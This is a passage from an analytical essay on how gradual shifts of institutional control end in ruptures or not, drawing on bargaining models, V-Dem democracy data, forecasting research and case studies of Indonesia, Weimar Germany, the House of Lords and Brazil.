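These models contain two kinds of sudden break. In the first, the declining side attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. Writers on politics often call this "preemptive", but Levy and other scholars of war call it "preventive" because it is meant to avoid fighting later under worse conditions. They reserve "preemptive" for an attack by people who feel they have no choice. In the second, the rising side takes whatever is left.

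The territorial example shows why the defender may not resist the final seizure. When the defender's share is down to 10 per cent, fighting is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The challenger can then take the remaining 10 per cent in one step, ten times as large as any earlier slice, because the defender gains nothing by resisting. Fearon notes that a state in this position may prefer to give up its sovereignty quietly.

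An early strike is more likely to involve serious fighting, because both sides have a real chance of winning. It also happens only if a step is large enough to provoke the losers, or if they can see what later steps will bring. The final seizure requires only that the losers have become weak. Either can be a rupture. The generals' coup may remove the president but also abolish the procedures it was supposed to protect, and a president who closes an already powerless parliament removes the last legal way to reverse the shift of power.

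In a thesis, Zhu found that leaders who came to power through coups lost it sooner than incumbents who illegally extended their own power through "autocoups". This fits the idea that rulers make a final seizure of power when they are already strong. But incumbents may also be cautious about when they attempt an autocoup, so the comparison can't show that autocoups themselves make leaders safer.

### When fear of a coup is enough

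The threat of a coup can change institutions even if no coup happens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders who see a coup or an uprising coming act to prevent it, so counts of actual coups miss much of the effect of these threats. They estimated each leader's risk of a coup or a revolution from the leader's health and experience, the economy and existing institutions, then tested whether these risks predicted later changes in how many people the leader depended on for support.

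The estimated risks of coups and revolts predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolts did. Leaders who mainly faced a risk of coups tended to make their regimes more autocratic, often by purging supporters, while those who mainly risked revolt tended to liberalise. When both risks were high, institutions became volatile and the direction of change was hard to predict.

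The main weakness is that nobody observed the leaders' fears. An economic crisis might lead to reform because it makes a revolt more likely, or because a foreign lender demands reform. Still, a threat can plausibly speed up the shift of power it was meant to stop. If generals let a president suspect a coup, the president may dismiss them before they decide whether to attempt one.

### Hidden strength and divided losers

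The condition for a fight assumes that both sides know their chances. In early 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even. Japan had better intelligence, but couldn't reveal its plans without making them less likely to work. According to Fearon, Russia therefore refused concessions it might otherwise have made, and Japan attacked.

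The same error can prevent a bargain over a small step. In the first period of the six-step example, the rising side has to offer 0.95 to keep the peace. If it thinks the declining side's chance of winning is 0.5 when the true chance is 0.6, it will offer only 0.85. The declining side will fight, even though the rising side could have offered 0.95.

Better information doesn't always prevent a fight. Powell points to British leaders in the 1930s, who at first didn't know how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. A defender who makes small concessions may be trying to find out whether the other side will stop, and may fight after learning that it won't.

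It is also hard to test whether expected decline causes fights. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that researchers need to know how leaders expected power to shift, which may differ from how it did shift. Measures of armies or economies can't directly show what leaders expected.

Many of these models treat each side as a single person, which is perhaps their most serious limitation for the study of institutions. Suppose ten generals would gain 0.4 between them from a coup, or 0.04 each, but whoever moves first runs an extra personal risk equivalent to losing 0.1. All ten want the coup, but none will start it unless they can coordinate or one expects the others to follow, as in a threshold cascade. Powell notes that factions can also cause a fight that their side as a whole would avoid, if its leaders expect a war to keep them in office.

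*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) considers power divided among three people instead of two. Two of them may join forces against the third even though they expect to turn on each other afterwards, or two may fight while the third stays out. So a ruler who is still too weak to face all his rivals together may be able to remove them one at a time, with some rivals helping him against others.

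Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Consolidation*, similarly criticises explanations that attribute a dictator's rise to elites' failure to stop him, because these explanations overlook the tactics he used against the elites. If a ruler has deliberately divided his opponents, we can infer little from the absence of a coup about whether they thought his last step was worth resisting.

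## How often does slow erosion of democratic control end in a break, and can the break be predicted?

Bargaining models explain why a shift of power can end in a fight, but not how often it does. Estimating the frequency requires a long record of many countries, and the most detailed one covers the decline of democracies. In that record, most democracies that start to decline substantially go on to break down, and about half of those later recover. Many of the breakdowns since 2000 were gradual, with no single day on which democracy ended.

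### How V-Dem measures decline

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 experts rate features of countries' politics, such as how much the government censors the media. A statistical model combines their ratings into scores with a margin of uncertainty. V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. Its liberal democracy index adds civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government.

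Autocratization is a substantial decline in a country's democratic qualities, whatever its starting point. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) date an episode using an electoral index. It starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends if the index goes five years without a further fall, rises by 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. A country that loses 0.02 a year therefore qualifies only in the fifth year, and researchers then date the start back to the first.

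V-Dem also sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. To be an electoral democracy, a country must score above 0.5 on the electoral index and meet some minimum standards for elections. A democracy counts as broken down if it becomes a closed autocracy, or if it stays an electoral autocracy for at least one election or five years. A U-turn is a decline followed by a substantial recovery that begins within five years of the decline's end.

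### Breakdowns, near misses and reversals

Boese and colleagues found 96 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 84 of which had ended. Nord and Lindberg (2025) later extended the count to 2023. The last two rows of the table overlap because they cover mostly the same years.

| Count | Period | Episodes with a known outcome | Ended in breakdown | Stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
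| Boese and colleagues | 1900–1992 | 37 | 29 | 8 |
| Boese and colleagues | 1993–2019 | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| Nord and Lindberg | 1994–2023 | 49 | 40 | 9 |

The breakdown rate is close to 80 per cent in every row. A revised version of the last count, from the V-Dem Institute, has 41 breakdowns instead of 40.

Episodes of democratic decline are uncommon. Since 1993, about 2.7 per cent of stable democracies have entered one each year, up from 1.7 per cent before. At the newer rate, a democracy with average risk has about a 24 per cent chance of starting to decline within ten years. There is usually some time to respond once decline has started. In Boese and colleagues' data, democracies spent a combined 451 years in episodes, and about one in seven of those years (65) ended in breakdown.

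Reversals are common too, but they usually come after democracy has broken down. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, found 98 reversals, or "U-turns", between 1900 and 2022. These made up 48 per cent of all episodes, including those that began in autocracies, and 70 per cent of episodes in the last 30 years. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 came after a breakdown. Nord (2025) has since updated the totals to 102 U-turns in 198 episodes.

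According to Nord and Lindberg, democracy returned after 54 per cent of the breakdowns since 1994. Combined with their count of breakdowns, this implies that out of 100 declining democracies, about 18 stop short of breakdown, 44 break down and recover, and 38 break down and have not recovered so far. These figures are rough because some percentages in their brief don't match its counts.

An escape from breakdown may also be temporary. Boese and colleagues cited Benin as a democracy that had survived an episode between 2007 and 2012, but it broke down in 2019. In January 2025 Nord and Lindberg listed the United States among the recent survivors, but V-Dem's scores for 2025 showed it declining again.

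### Why other researchers find more survival

*Why Democracies Survive* reports that from 1920 to 2019, backsliding democracies survived more often than they broke down. Kaufman (2025) likewise writes that far more backsliding episodes stop short of an outright return to autocracy than end in one.

Different thresholds could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose 100 democracies begin to slip, and 60 of them stop before they have lost 0.10. V-Dem does not count those 60 as episodes. If 31 of the other 40 break down, the breakdown rate is 77.5 per cent of V-Dem's episodes but only 31 per cent of all the democracies that slipped. In 2025, 24 countries had lost between 0.05 and 0.10, and V-Dem will count them as episodes only if they lose more. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to democracies that have already declined a good deal, not to those showing the first signs of trouble.

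Choosing cases by their outcomes causes a worse distortion. *When Democracy Breaks* studies eleven breakdowns and finds that erosion began long before the end in every one. Because it covers only breakdowns, it cannot show how often erosion leads to one. Williamson, Akor and Edgell, in *Democracy in Trouble*, avoid part of this problem by pairing five democracies that survived an attack by their own leaders with similar ones that did not.

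V-Dem's record also depends on expert judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little global decline over the previous decade, and that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little sign of such a bias, but neither side can settle the matter because neither can observe the true level of democracy.

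### A breakdown is not always a rupture

In V-Dem's data, a breakdown occurs when a country's score on an index falls below a threshold. Suppose a country's score falls by 0.02 a year from 0.59 to 0.41. It drops below 0.5 in the fifth year, but no more control shifts in that year than in any other. If the opposition can still win an election and take office, the losers can also regain power under the old rules, so the breakdown fails two of the three tests for a rupture.

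V-Dem's researchers classified Mauritius as an electoral autocracy in 2023, after the government had censored the media and harassed journalists. Voters removed that government at an ordinary general election in 2024. Zambia became an electoral autocracy in 2013, and its opposition won the presidency in 2021. Both cases count as breakdowns that were later reversed, but in both countries voters had always been able to remove the government through an election.

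A rupture can also happen without a democratic breakdown. In 2024, the Emir of Kuwait dissolved the National Assembly and suspended it indefinitely. Its members lost their power to check him and had no procedure for getting it back. The event does not appear among the breakdowns because Kuwait was already a closed autocracy.

The United States in 2025 shows that a rapid decline in democracy can still be reversible. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026* that the country's score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, the largest annual fall in American history. Only six larger one-year falls have occurred worldwide since 2000, five after military coups and one after a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes extra power. A decline of similar size took more than four years in Hungary, eight in Serbia and about a decade in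 India and Turkey.

Much of the American fall came from the rating of Congress's ability to check the president, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61. That change was fast, and it concerns who can decide. But V-Dem still classified the country as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025, and a new Congress could use its powers again without changing any rule, so the change was not a rupture by the third test at that point. V-Dem's experts rate the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score relies on ratings of the 2024 election, and the November 2026 midterms will first affect the 2026 scores.

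In a commentary included in the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the start and end points of episodes "in many respects arbitrary". They think the report overstates the global decline, since the scores of 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly in 2025, but they agree that the decline in the United States is real and exceptionally large.

### How many breakdowns came by a sudden act?

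Coups are easier to date than other kinds of break. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. In *How Democracies Fall Apart* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz attributed 64 per cent of democratic collapses between 1946 and 1999 to coups. For 2000 to 2010, they attributed about 40 per cent to coups and the same share to elected leaders who gradually took more power.

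Nancy Bermeo found in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more common. In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, often through parliament or the courts. According to Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026), V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, finds from its scores that the present wave of decline is unfolding much more slowly than those of the twentieth century.

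Gradual takeovers are harder to count than coups. *Incumbent Takeovers*, by Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup, treats a takeover as an act by which a leader significantly reduces the formal or informal limits on executive power. This definition is easy to apply when a president sends soldiers to close parliament. But if a leader replaces one judge a year for seven years, researchers have to decide whether to count one takeover, seven or none, and those who decide differently will produce datasets with different takeover rates.

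The countries in the 2026 report give a rough idea of the current balance. At the end of 2025, 28 countries that had begun as democracies were in decline, and democracy had already broken down in 15 of them. Twelve of these are fairly easy to classify:

| How democracy broke down | Countries |
|---|---|
| Military coup | Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger |
| Civil war | Libya |
| Under elected leaders already in office | El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nicaragua, Serbia |

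Eight of the twelve therefore belong to the gradual group. V-Dem judges that Hungary and India stopped being democracies, but it is hard to say on which day either did. It dates Hungary's change to 2018, eight years after Viktor Orbán took office, and no event that year stands out as the moment when control passed.

A gradual decline can still include a sudden step. In May 2021, El Salvador's new legislature, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, removed the judges of the constitutional court at its first session. Their replacements then allowed Bukele to run for a second term despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of the country's democratic decline between 2019 and 2021 to that of a military coup. Removing the judges comes close to a rupture because the court could have stopped the steps that followed.

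A self-coup usually completes a process of erosion that the same leader began, like the final seizure of power in the bargaining models. A military coup brings in new people, who may be reacting to the erosion or have reasons of their own. In Mali, corruption and weak parties had eroded democracy by 2012, but the coup that March also followed a rebellion in the north. A count of breakdowns that came after erosion would include Mali even if the rebellion was the main cause of the coup.

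### Which conditions go with each outcome?

Boese and colleagues tested which conditions were associated with a democracy surviving an episode, and the clearest was a judiciary that could constrain the government. In an average year of an episode, about 86 per cent of democracies avoided breakdown. Their estimate implies that a democracy whose courts score 0.2 higher than in this average case, on a scale from 0 to 1, has about a 93 per cent chance of doing so. Over five years, the chance of avoiding breakdown is 68 per cent for the democracy with higher-scoring courts and 46 per cent for the average one.

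Democracy was also more likely to survive in countries with longer experience of it. The same was true of countries with more democratic neighbours, though the evidence for this is weaker. Richer countries were somewhat less likely to start declining, but income made no clear difference once a decline had begun. A coup had by far the largest effect. From the same starting point, it would cut the chance of surviving the year from 86 per cent to about 8 per cent. This is partly true by definition, since a successful coup usually is the breakdown.

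Boese and colleagues found no significant effect for legislatures and concluded that legislatures can do little to stop a decline. The evidence for that is thin because the estimate, though close to zero, has a margin of error wide enough to include an effect almost half as large as the one for courts.

The finding about courts is also only a correlation across 352 country-years. Strong courts may protect democracy, or courts may stay strong mainly where the leader is too weak to attack them. The correlation could also arise because experts who are pessimistic about a country rate both its courts and its elections lower.

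There are no comparable estimates for U-turns. Nord and Lindberg conclude from case studies that recovery often involves mass protest, a united opposition, court support and pressure from abroad, usually around an election. When a democracy avoids breakdown, voters have typically removed the leader, as in Brazil and Poland. Attempts to remove a leader by irregular means tend to end in breakdown, which fits the earlier finding that dictators take power from their allies faster after a failed coup.

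Timing also seems to matter. The average U-turn comes about five years after the decline begins, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. But declines that are easy to reverse would tend to end early anyway, so this doesn't prove that acting sooner would have reversed the others.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Critical slowing down is the slower recovery from shocks that precedes a tipping point. In principle, it could warn of a break even while an institution looks stable, because it depends on how the system responds to shocks rather than on its average level.

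The earlier tipping equation, dx/dt = r + x − x³, shows how large the effect can be. In that model, the defenders lose control when the pressure r reaches about 0.385. The table gives the time a small disturbance takes to shrink by half, the correlation between the balance of control in one period and the next, and the variance of random fluctuations relative to its value when r is 0.

| Pressure (r) | Time to halve a disturbance | Correlation between periods | Relative variance |
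|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the slowdown in recovery comes very late. When the pressure is halfway to the tipping point, a disturbance still fades about two thirds as fast as it did at the start.

The best evidence comes from ecology and climate science. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added predatory fish to a lake, using a neighbouring lake as a comparison, and found warning signals in the food web more than a year before the shift was complete. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found slowing before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The closest evidence for human institutions is probably a 2021 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who used tree rings to date building activity in the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Recovery from disturbances slowed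 before several major transformations. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for the same slowing before stock market crashes and did not find it, although prices did become more volatile.

False alarms are common for several reasons. Fluctuations may last longer only because the shocks last longer, as when a short recession gives way to a long one. Some systems also recover more slowly before a smooth change. And scientists who look only at systems that collapsed can mistake chance patterns for warnings. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in 2012 with simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point. A few collapsed by chance, and the data from those few often seemed to contain a warning, because a run of bad luck looks like slow recovery.

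The method also misses breaks caused by one large shock. In the equation, when r is 0.2, the defenders' position is still stable, but a single shock of about 0.67 is enough to give the challengers control. No slowing comes before such a shock. Coups and rulers' decisions to close parliament may often be shocks of this kind.

Data on democracy are poorly suited to the method. With 20 yearly scores, an estimate of the correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so researchers could not reliably tell the first row of the table from the second. Most declines in democracies last only about five years before they end or the democracy breaks down. V-Dem also carries its election ratings forward from one election to the next, which makes neighbouring years look alike even if nothing in the country has slowed down.

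### How well do forecasts perform?

Forecasters have had more success with ordinary statistical models. A well-known 2010 model by Jack Goldstone and colleagues used a few measures, chiefly regime type, to predict civil wars and sharp falls in democracy two years ahead. It was more than 80 per cent accurate in separating countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

Even with such accuracy, most warnings would be false alarms, because declines are rare. At the recent rate, 27 declines would begin in 1,000 country-years. A model that catches 80 per cent of democracies about to decline and correctly clears 80 per cent of the rest would catch about 22 of these declines but also raise about 195 false alarms, so only about one warning in ten would be right.

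Models can also go out of date. *The Future Is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby et al., 2020) tested Goldstone's model on later years and found that it performed relatively poorly. The model had performed best on 1995 to 2004, the years its creators used to check it. The causes of instability seem to change over time, which makes it hard to apply the historical record to a new kind of transition.

Coup forecasts have similar limits. Martin Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups and found that slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence were among the few reliable ones. These factors help to rank countries by risk but are of little use for predicting when a coup will happen. Even if a country's risk is 10 per cent a year, several times the world average, a forecaster who predicts no coup every year will be right nine years out of ten.

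V-Dem's watchlist offers a small test of whether slow declines are easier to foresee than sudden ones. The list is a simple extrapolation that picks out countries already most of the way to the threshold of 0.10. The 2026 report added ten countries to those it classes as declining. The previous year's report had put four of them (Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo) on the watchlist and had named Croatia and Italy as near misses. It had not flagged Kuwait or the United States, whose scores fell furthest of the ten in 2025.

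## What separates cases that broke from cases that did not?

V-Dem's scores can show that a country's democracy is declining, but not who might have stopped it or why they didn't. Following four cases with different outcomes step by step helps answer those questions. In Indonesia and Germany, a slow shift of control ended in a sudden break. Britain's House of Lords lost its power in stages over more than a century. Brazil's democracy eroded, survived an attempt to overturn an election and partly recovered.

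### Indonesia, 1966–1998

Mahoney and Thelen cite Indonesia as a case in which efforts to keep a regime stable helped bring about its collapse. They draw on Dan Slater's study of Suharto, a general who took over emergency powers in March 1966. The army had put down a coup attempt the previous autumn and then, with allied militias, killed hundreds of thousands of communists and suspected sympathisers.

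Slater separates the power to make decisions from the power to carry them out. At first the generals held both. Suharto was first among equals, and twelve military advisers divided fields such as the economy and intelligence among themselves. Decision-making power then shifted to Suharto without a coup or a new constitution. By late 1995 a brigadier general complained that only Suharto made decisions and that the army merely implemented them.

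Suharto could not push the army aside, so he began with layering, building up civilian organisations next to it. The most important was Golkar, a loose alliance of more than 200 groups that the army had sponsored as a counterweight to the communists. Suharto and his allies merged the groups into seven, made civil servants declare their loyalty to Golkar and turned it into a machine for winning elections. In 1973 they forced the remaining parties to merge into two.

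Suharto then turned these organisations into instruments of personal rule through what Slater calls "packing" (filling posts with loyalists), "rigging" (changing the rules for choosing leaders) and "circumvention" (sending money and influence around the bodies that would normally control them). In 1978, for example, Suharto gained the right to appoint Golkar's central board, and state banks had to give 8 per cent of their profits to foundations he controlled.

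The generals were best placed to stop Suharto, but each step he took removed only one or two of them from their positions and usually helped a rival. After riots in January 1974, he forced out General Soemitro, who led a powerful security command. This benefited Ali Murtopo, a general with ambitions for Golkar. In the 1980s Suharto built up Golkar under Sudharmono, a staff general without battle experience, against the armed forces' commander, Benny Moerdani. Moerdani lost his command in 1988. Sudharmono became vice president that year but lost the chairmanship of Golkar within months. In 1980 a group led by retired generals publicly protested against Suharto's use of the army for his own ends, but these generals no longer commanded troops.

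By the mid-1990s neither the army nor Golkar had much say in decisions, so neither had much reason to defend Suharto. His opponents were using organisations that he had created or tolerated. Megawati Sukarnoputri, the daughter of the previous president, won control of one of the two permitted opposition parties in 1993. Amien Rais raised the question of presidential succession from inside an association of Muslim intellectuals that Suharto had founded to counterbalance the army.

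The Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia in the second half of 1997, and by early 1998 the rupiah had lost more than three quarters of its value against the dollar. In March 1998 Suharto began another term with a cabinet that included his eldest daughter. On 12 May security forces killed four student protesters in Jakarta, and more than a thousand people died in the riots that followed. Military officers were divided between Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, and the armed forces' commander, Wiranto. On 18 May Golkar's chairman asked Suharto to resign, while students occupied parliament. On 20 May fourteen ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet, and Suharto resigned the next day.

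The financial crisis came from outside, but Slater argues that Suharto's personal rule made it worse. Nobody could check the president's changes of mind, so economic policy swung unpredictably and investors panicked. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had also concentrated power, but he kept office through the same crisis with a dominant ruling party behind him. Slater concludes that personal rule makes a regime brittle only when it weakens the army or party that enforces decisions, or turns the two against each other. He accepts that nobody can say whether Suharto would have lasted longer if he had relied on the army alone.

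Control changed hands twice in Indonesia, with a different loser each time. The generals lost their say in decisions to Suharto so gradually that no single step was a rupture. Suharto then lost power in about ten weeks. He resigned and his vice president succeeded him, as the constitution provided, so the resignation alone might not pass the last test for a rupture. But within about a year Indonesia had legalised new parties and held a free election, and the managed system that had kept returning Suharto to office was gone.

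### Germany, 1930–1933

Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president take emergency measures to restore public order, which the parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel by a simple majority. The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used the article more than a hundred times, partly to defend the republic against uprisings and economic collapse. This set a precedent for using the article broadly well before anyone used it to replace parliamentary government.

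In March 1930 the last government with a parliamentary majority broke up over unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor and let him use Article 48 if parliament refused to support him. In July the Reichstag rejected part of Brüning's budget, and he issued the measures by decree. The Reichstag narrowly voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag, and Brüning issued a new version of the decree before the election.

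The text of Article 48 had not changed, so this was conversion, and it happened even though the Reichstag had a clear veto. Each use of that veto risked an election, and elections were helping the Nazis, who went from 12 seats to 107 in September 1930 and to 230 in July 1932. The Social Democrats disliked Brüning's cuts but stopped supporting motions against his decrees because they feared the next government would be worse and wanted to protect their coalition with his party in Prussia, the largest German state.

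The usual counts show how quickly decrees replaced laws.

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Decrees as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 5% |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 56% |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 93% |

By this measure almost all control had shifted before Hitler took office, though the Reichstag could still cancel decrees and vote out a chancellor. In September 1932 it passed a motion of no confidence in Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, by 512 votes to 42. But the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of the seats and would never have governed with each other, so the Reichstag could not produce a government.

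The Social Democrats had one more source of strength, the Prussian government and its large police force. On 20 July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to depose that government. Its ministers went to court instead of resisting. The army was against them, and with about six million people out of work, they doubted a general strike would hold. In October the court gave them a partial victory, but Papen kept control of the police.

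Hindenburg appointed Hitler as chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber on 27 February, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution.

The Enabling Act of 1933 needed the votes of two thirds of the deputies present, or 359 of 538, and passed by 444 to 94. The Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian ally supplied about 90 of the votes in favour. If they had voted against it, the act would have failed by a handful of votes, even with every Communist deputy in prison, in hiding or otherwise excluded. The Centre accepted Hitler's unenforceable promises to respect the Church and the courts. Nazi stormtroopers stood in the building, and the party's leaders also feared what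 would happen to their members if they refused.

The Enabling Act of March 1933 was a clear rupture. It passed 52 days after Hitler became chancellor, and by July his government had banned every other party. The Act took only the last few per cent of lawmaking from the Reichstag, but it also removed the Reichstag's means of recovering the lawmaking it had already lost.

*Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015) casts doubt on whether Germany had a settled institution to erode. It treats the years from 1918 to 1949 as a rapid run of regimes, and attributes such instability to outside shocks, changing sets of actors, and a mismatch between what brings a regime about and what would sustain it. On this view, the republic of 1919 never became secure, and it largely lacked the long calm that precedes a break in friction models. The three years of decrees still help explain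 why Hitler faced so few obstacles, but many Germans had never accepted the republic's rules, even before the decrees.

### The House of Lords, 1909 to the present

In 1909 Britain's upper house consisted almost entirely of hereditary peers, most of them Conservatives, and it could veto any bill. By convention it did not reject budgets, but that November it voted down the Liberal government's budget, which raised taxes on land and high incomes to pay for pensions and warships.

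The Liberals kept office after an election in January 1910, but they now needed the votes of Irish nationalists, who wanted to end the Lords' veto because it blocked self-government for Ireland. The Lords then passed the budget, but the government still challenged their veto. King George V privately promised that if the Liberals won another election, he would create enough new peers to outvote the Conservatives. The Liberals stayed in power after the election of December 1910.

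The Lords had to choose between losing the veto and losing both the veto and their Conservative majority. On 10 August 1911 they accepted the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. Most Conservative peers abstained, but 37 voted with the government. If those 37 had also abstained, the bill would have failed by 94 to 114 and the king would have had to keep his promise.

The act ended the Lords' veto over budgets almost entirely and replaced their veto over most other laws with a delay of about two years. It passed two of the tests for a rupture, since it moved the power to decide and the change took less than two years in an institution dating from the Middle Ages. It failed the third because Conservatives could still win elections to the House of Commons and repeal the act by ordinary legislation. They governed for most of the years between the world wars and discussed restoring some of the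 Lords' powers, but never did.

A settlement in one institution can cause trouble in another. The Lords avoided a break partly by giving up a veto that opponents of Irish self-government depended on. Without it, a self-government law was certain to pass. By 1914 opponents in Ulster had raised roughly 100,000 volunteers to resist the law, and many people expected a civil war until the First World War began.

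Later changes came decades apart:

| Year | Change | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Labour cut the delay to about one year | Displacement of a rule |
| 1958 | Conservatives added life peers, whose titles their children do not inherit | Layering |
| 1999 | Labour removed all but 92 hereditary peers | Partial displacement |
| 2026 | Labour removed the automatic right of the rest | Completed displacement |

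The first concession made the next one harder to resist, as in Fearon's model of territory. Labour used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 act without the Lords' consent. But peers could still delay other business, which gave them some bargaining power. According to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*, the government let 92 hereditary peers stay in 1999 to avoid a rebellion. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but as the House of Lords Library explains, by-elections replaced those who left until the House paused the by-elections in 2024.

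The last hereditary peers also bargained. The bill that ended their centuries-old right to sit in the House of Lords received royal assent on 18 March 2026 and took effect at the end of April, after a compromise that let some of them return as life peers. These included 15 Conservatives and some crossbenchers, who belong to no party (Cowan 2026, *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*).

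Labour had several chances to abolish the House of Lords. Mahoney and Thelen stress that it chose to reform the chamber instead, and that the reformed Lords became a notable defender of civil liberties. Labour probably held back partly because an elected replacement would have had a stronger claim to resist the Commons. Hereditary peers no longer have any reserved seats, but the chamber's own future is still open. Parpworth (2026), in *Calling time on hereditary peers?*, lists retirement ages and attendance among the questions the new act leaves unresolved.

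### Brazil, 2016 to the present

In August 2016 Brazil's Senate removed President Dilma Rousseff for breaking budget rules. The vote followed the constitutional procedure, but her supporters argued that opponents had used impeachment, a remedy for serious crimes, to replace an unpopular president. In 2018 a corruption conviction kept former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva off the ballot, and Jair Bolsonaro won the election. The Supreme Court later annulled Lula's conviction.

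Bolsonaro appointed thousands of military personnel to civilian posts, attacked judges and claimed without evidence that voting machines were open to fraud. Most of these steps were small, and other institutions stopped some of the larger ones. In August 2021, a proposal to add printed ballots failed in the lower house, where it won 229 of the 308 votes it needed.

The Supreme Court also defended itself by stretching its own powers. From 2019 it opened investigations into threats and disinformation without a request from prosecutors, which is also a form of conversion. Godoy and Perovano (2026), in *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, warn that such exceptional measures may remain available after the crisis that justified them. The warning deserves attention because in Germany, Ebert's use of Article 48 to protect the republic helped make rule by decree look normal.

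On 30 October 2022 Lula beat Bolsonaro by 50.9 to 49.1 per cent. Timothy Power of Oxford University notes that this was the closest percentage result in any Brazilian presidential election, and that the independent electoral court announced it the same evening. The speaker of the lower house, an ally of Bolsonaro, accepted the result within hours. Many other allies had just won seats or governorships through the same voting machines. When Bolsonaro's party asked the court to discard votes, it challenged only the second round, not the first, in which it had become the largest party in the lower house.

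Bolsonaro then talked to the heads of the armed forces about a decree to overturn the election result. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to take part, and the army commander's refusal mattered most because the army had the troops. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. Many of them wanted the army to intervene, but it did not, and police cleared the buildings the same day. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. According to The Rio Times, he cannot hold office until about 2060.

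V-Dem now classes Brazil as a reversal of decline. Godoy and Perovano call the recovery partial and fragile, because the old checks work again but the causes of the decline remain. The October 2026 election supports their view. Bolsonaro's son Flávio led the first round but lost the second to Lula by 48.21 to 51.79 per cent, as Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reported. Flávio called for the vote to be annulled. Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026) reported his complaint that a Supreme Court judge had treated voters unequally by extending voting at some polling places.

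This time the challenge at least began in the courts. *Presidente do TSE afirma que eleições transcorreram dentro da normalidade* (Brito, 2026) reported that the head of the electoral court, a Jair Bolsonaro appointee to the Supreme Court, called the election normal and promised to examine complaints. In November another Supreme Court judge dismissed the fraud claims as "in vain" and pointed to audits in every state, according to *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (The Rio Times, 2026).

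### The four cases compared

In the table, "losers" are the people who were losing control during the slow phase, and "thresholds" are those of the people whose support could decide the outcome.

| | Indonesia | Germany | House of Lords | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of change | Layering and conversion, then displacement | Conversion, then displacement | Displacement in stages, with layering in 1958 | Conversion, then attempted displacement |
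| Step size | Small for decades, then very large | Growing, then very large | Large in 1911, then limited steps years apart | Mostly small, then a very large attempt |
| Losers' ability to retaliate | Strong among generals at first, weak by 1995 | Considerable until July 1932, then weak | Mainly delay after 1911 | Strong in courts, Congress and the states |
| Thresholds | Bunched by May 1998 | Bunched after January 1933 | Spread out | Spread out |
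| Trigger | Financial crisis, then the killing of students | Depression and coalition collapse, then Hitler's appointment | Rejection of the budget | Bolsonaro's election defeat |
| Outcome | Rupture that ended Suharto's rule | Rupture that completed the loss of control | Loss completed without a rupture | Partial reversal |

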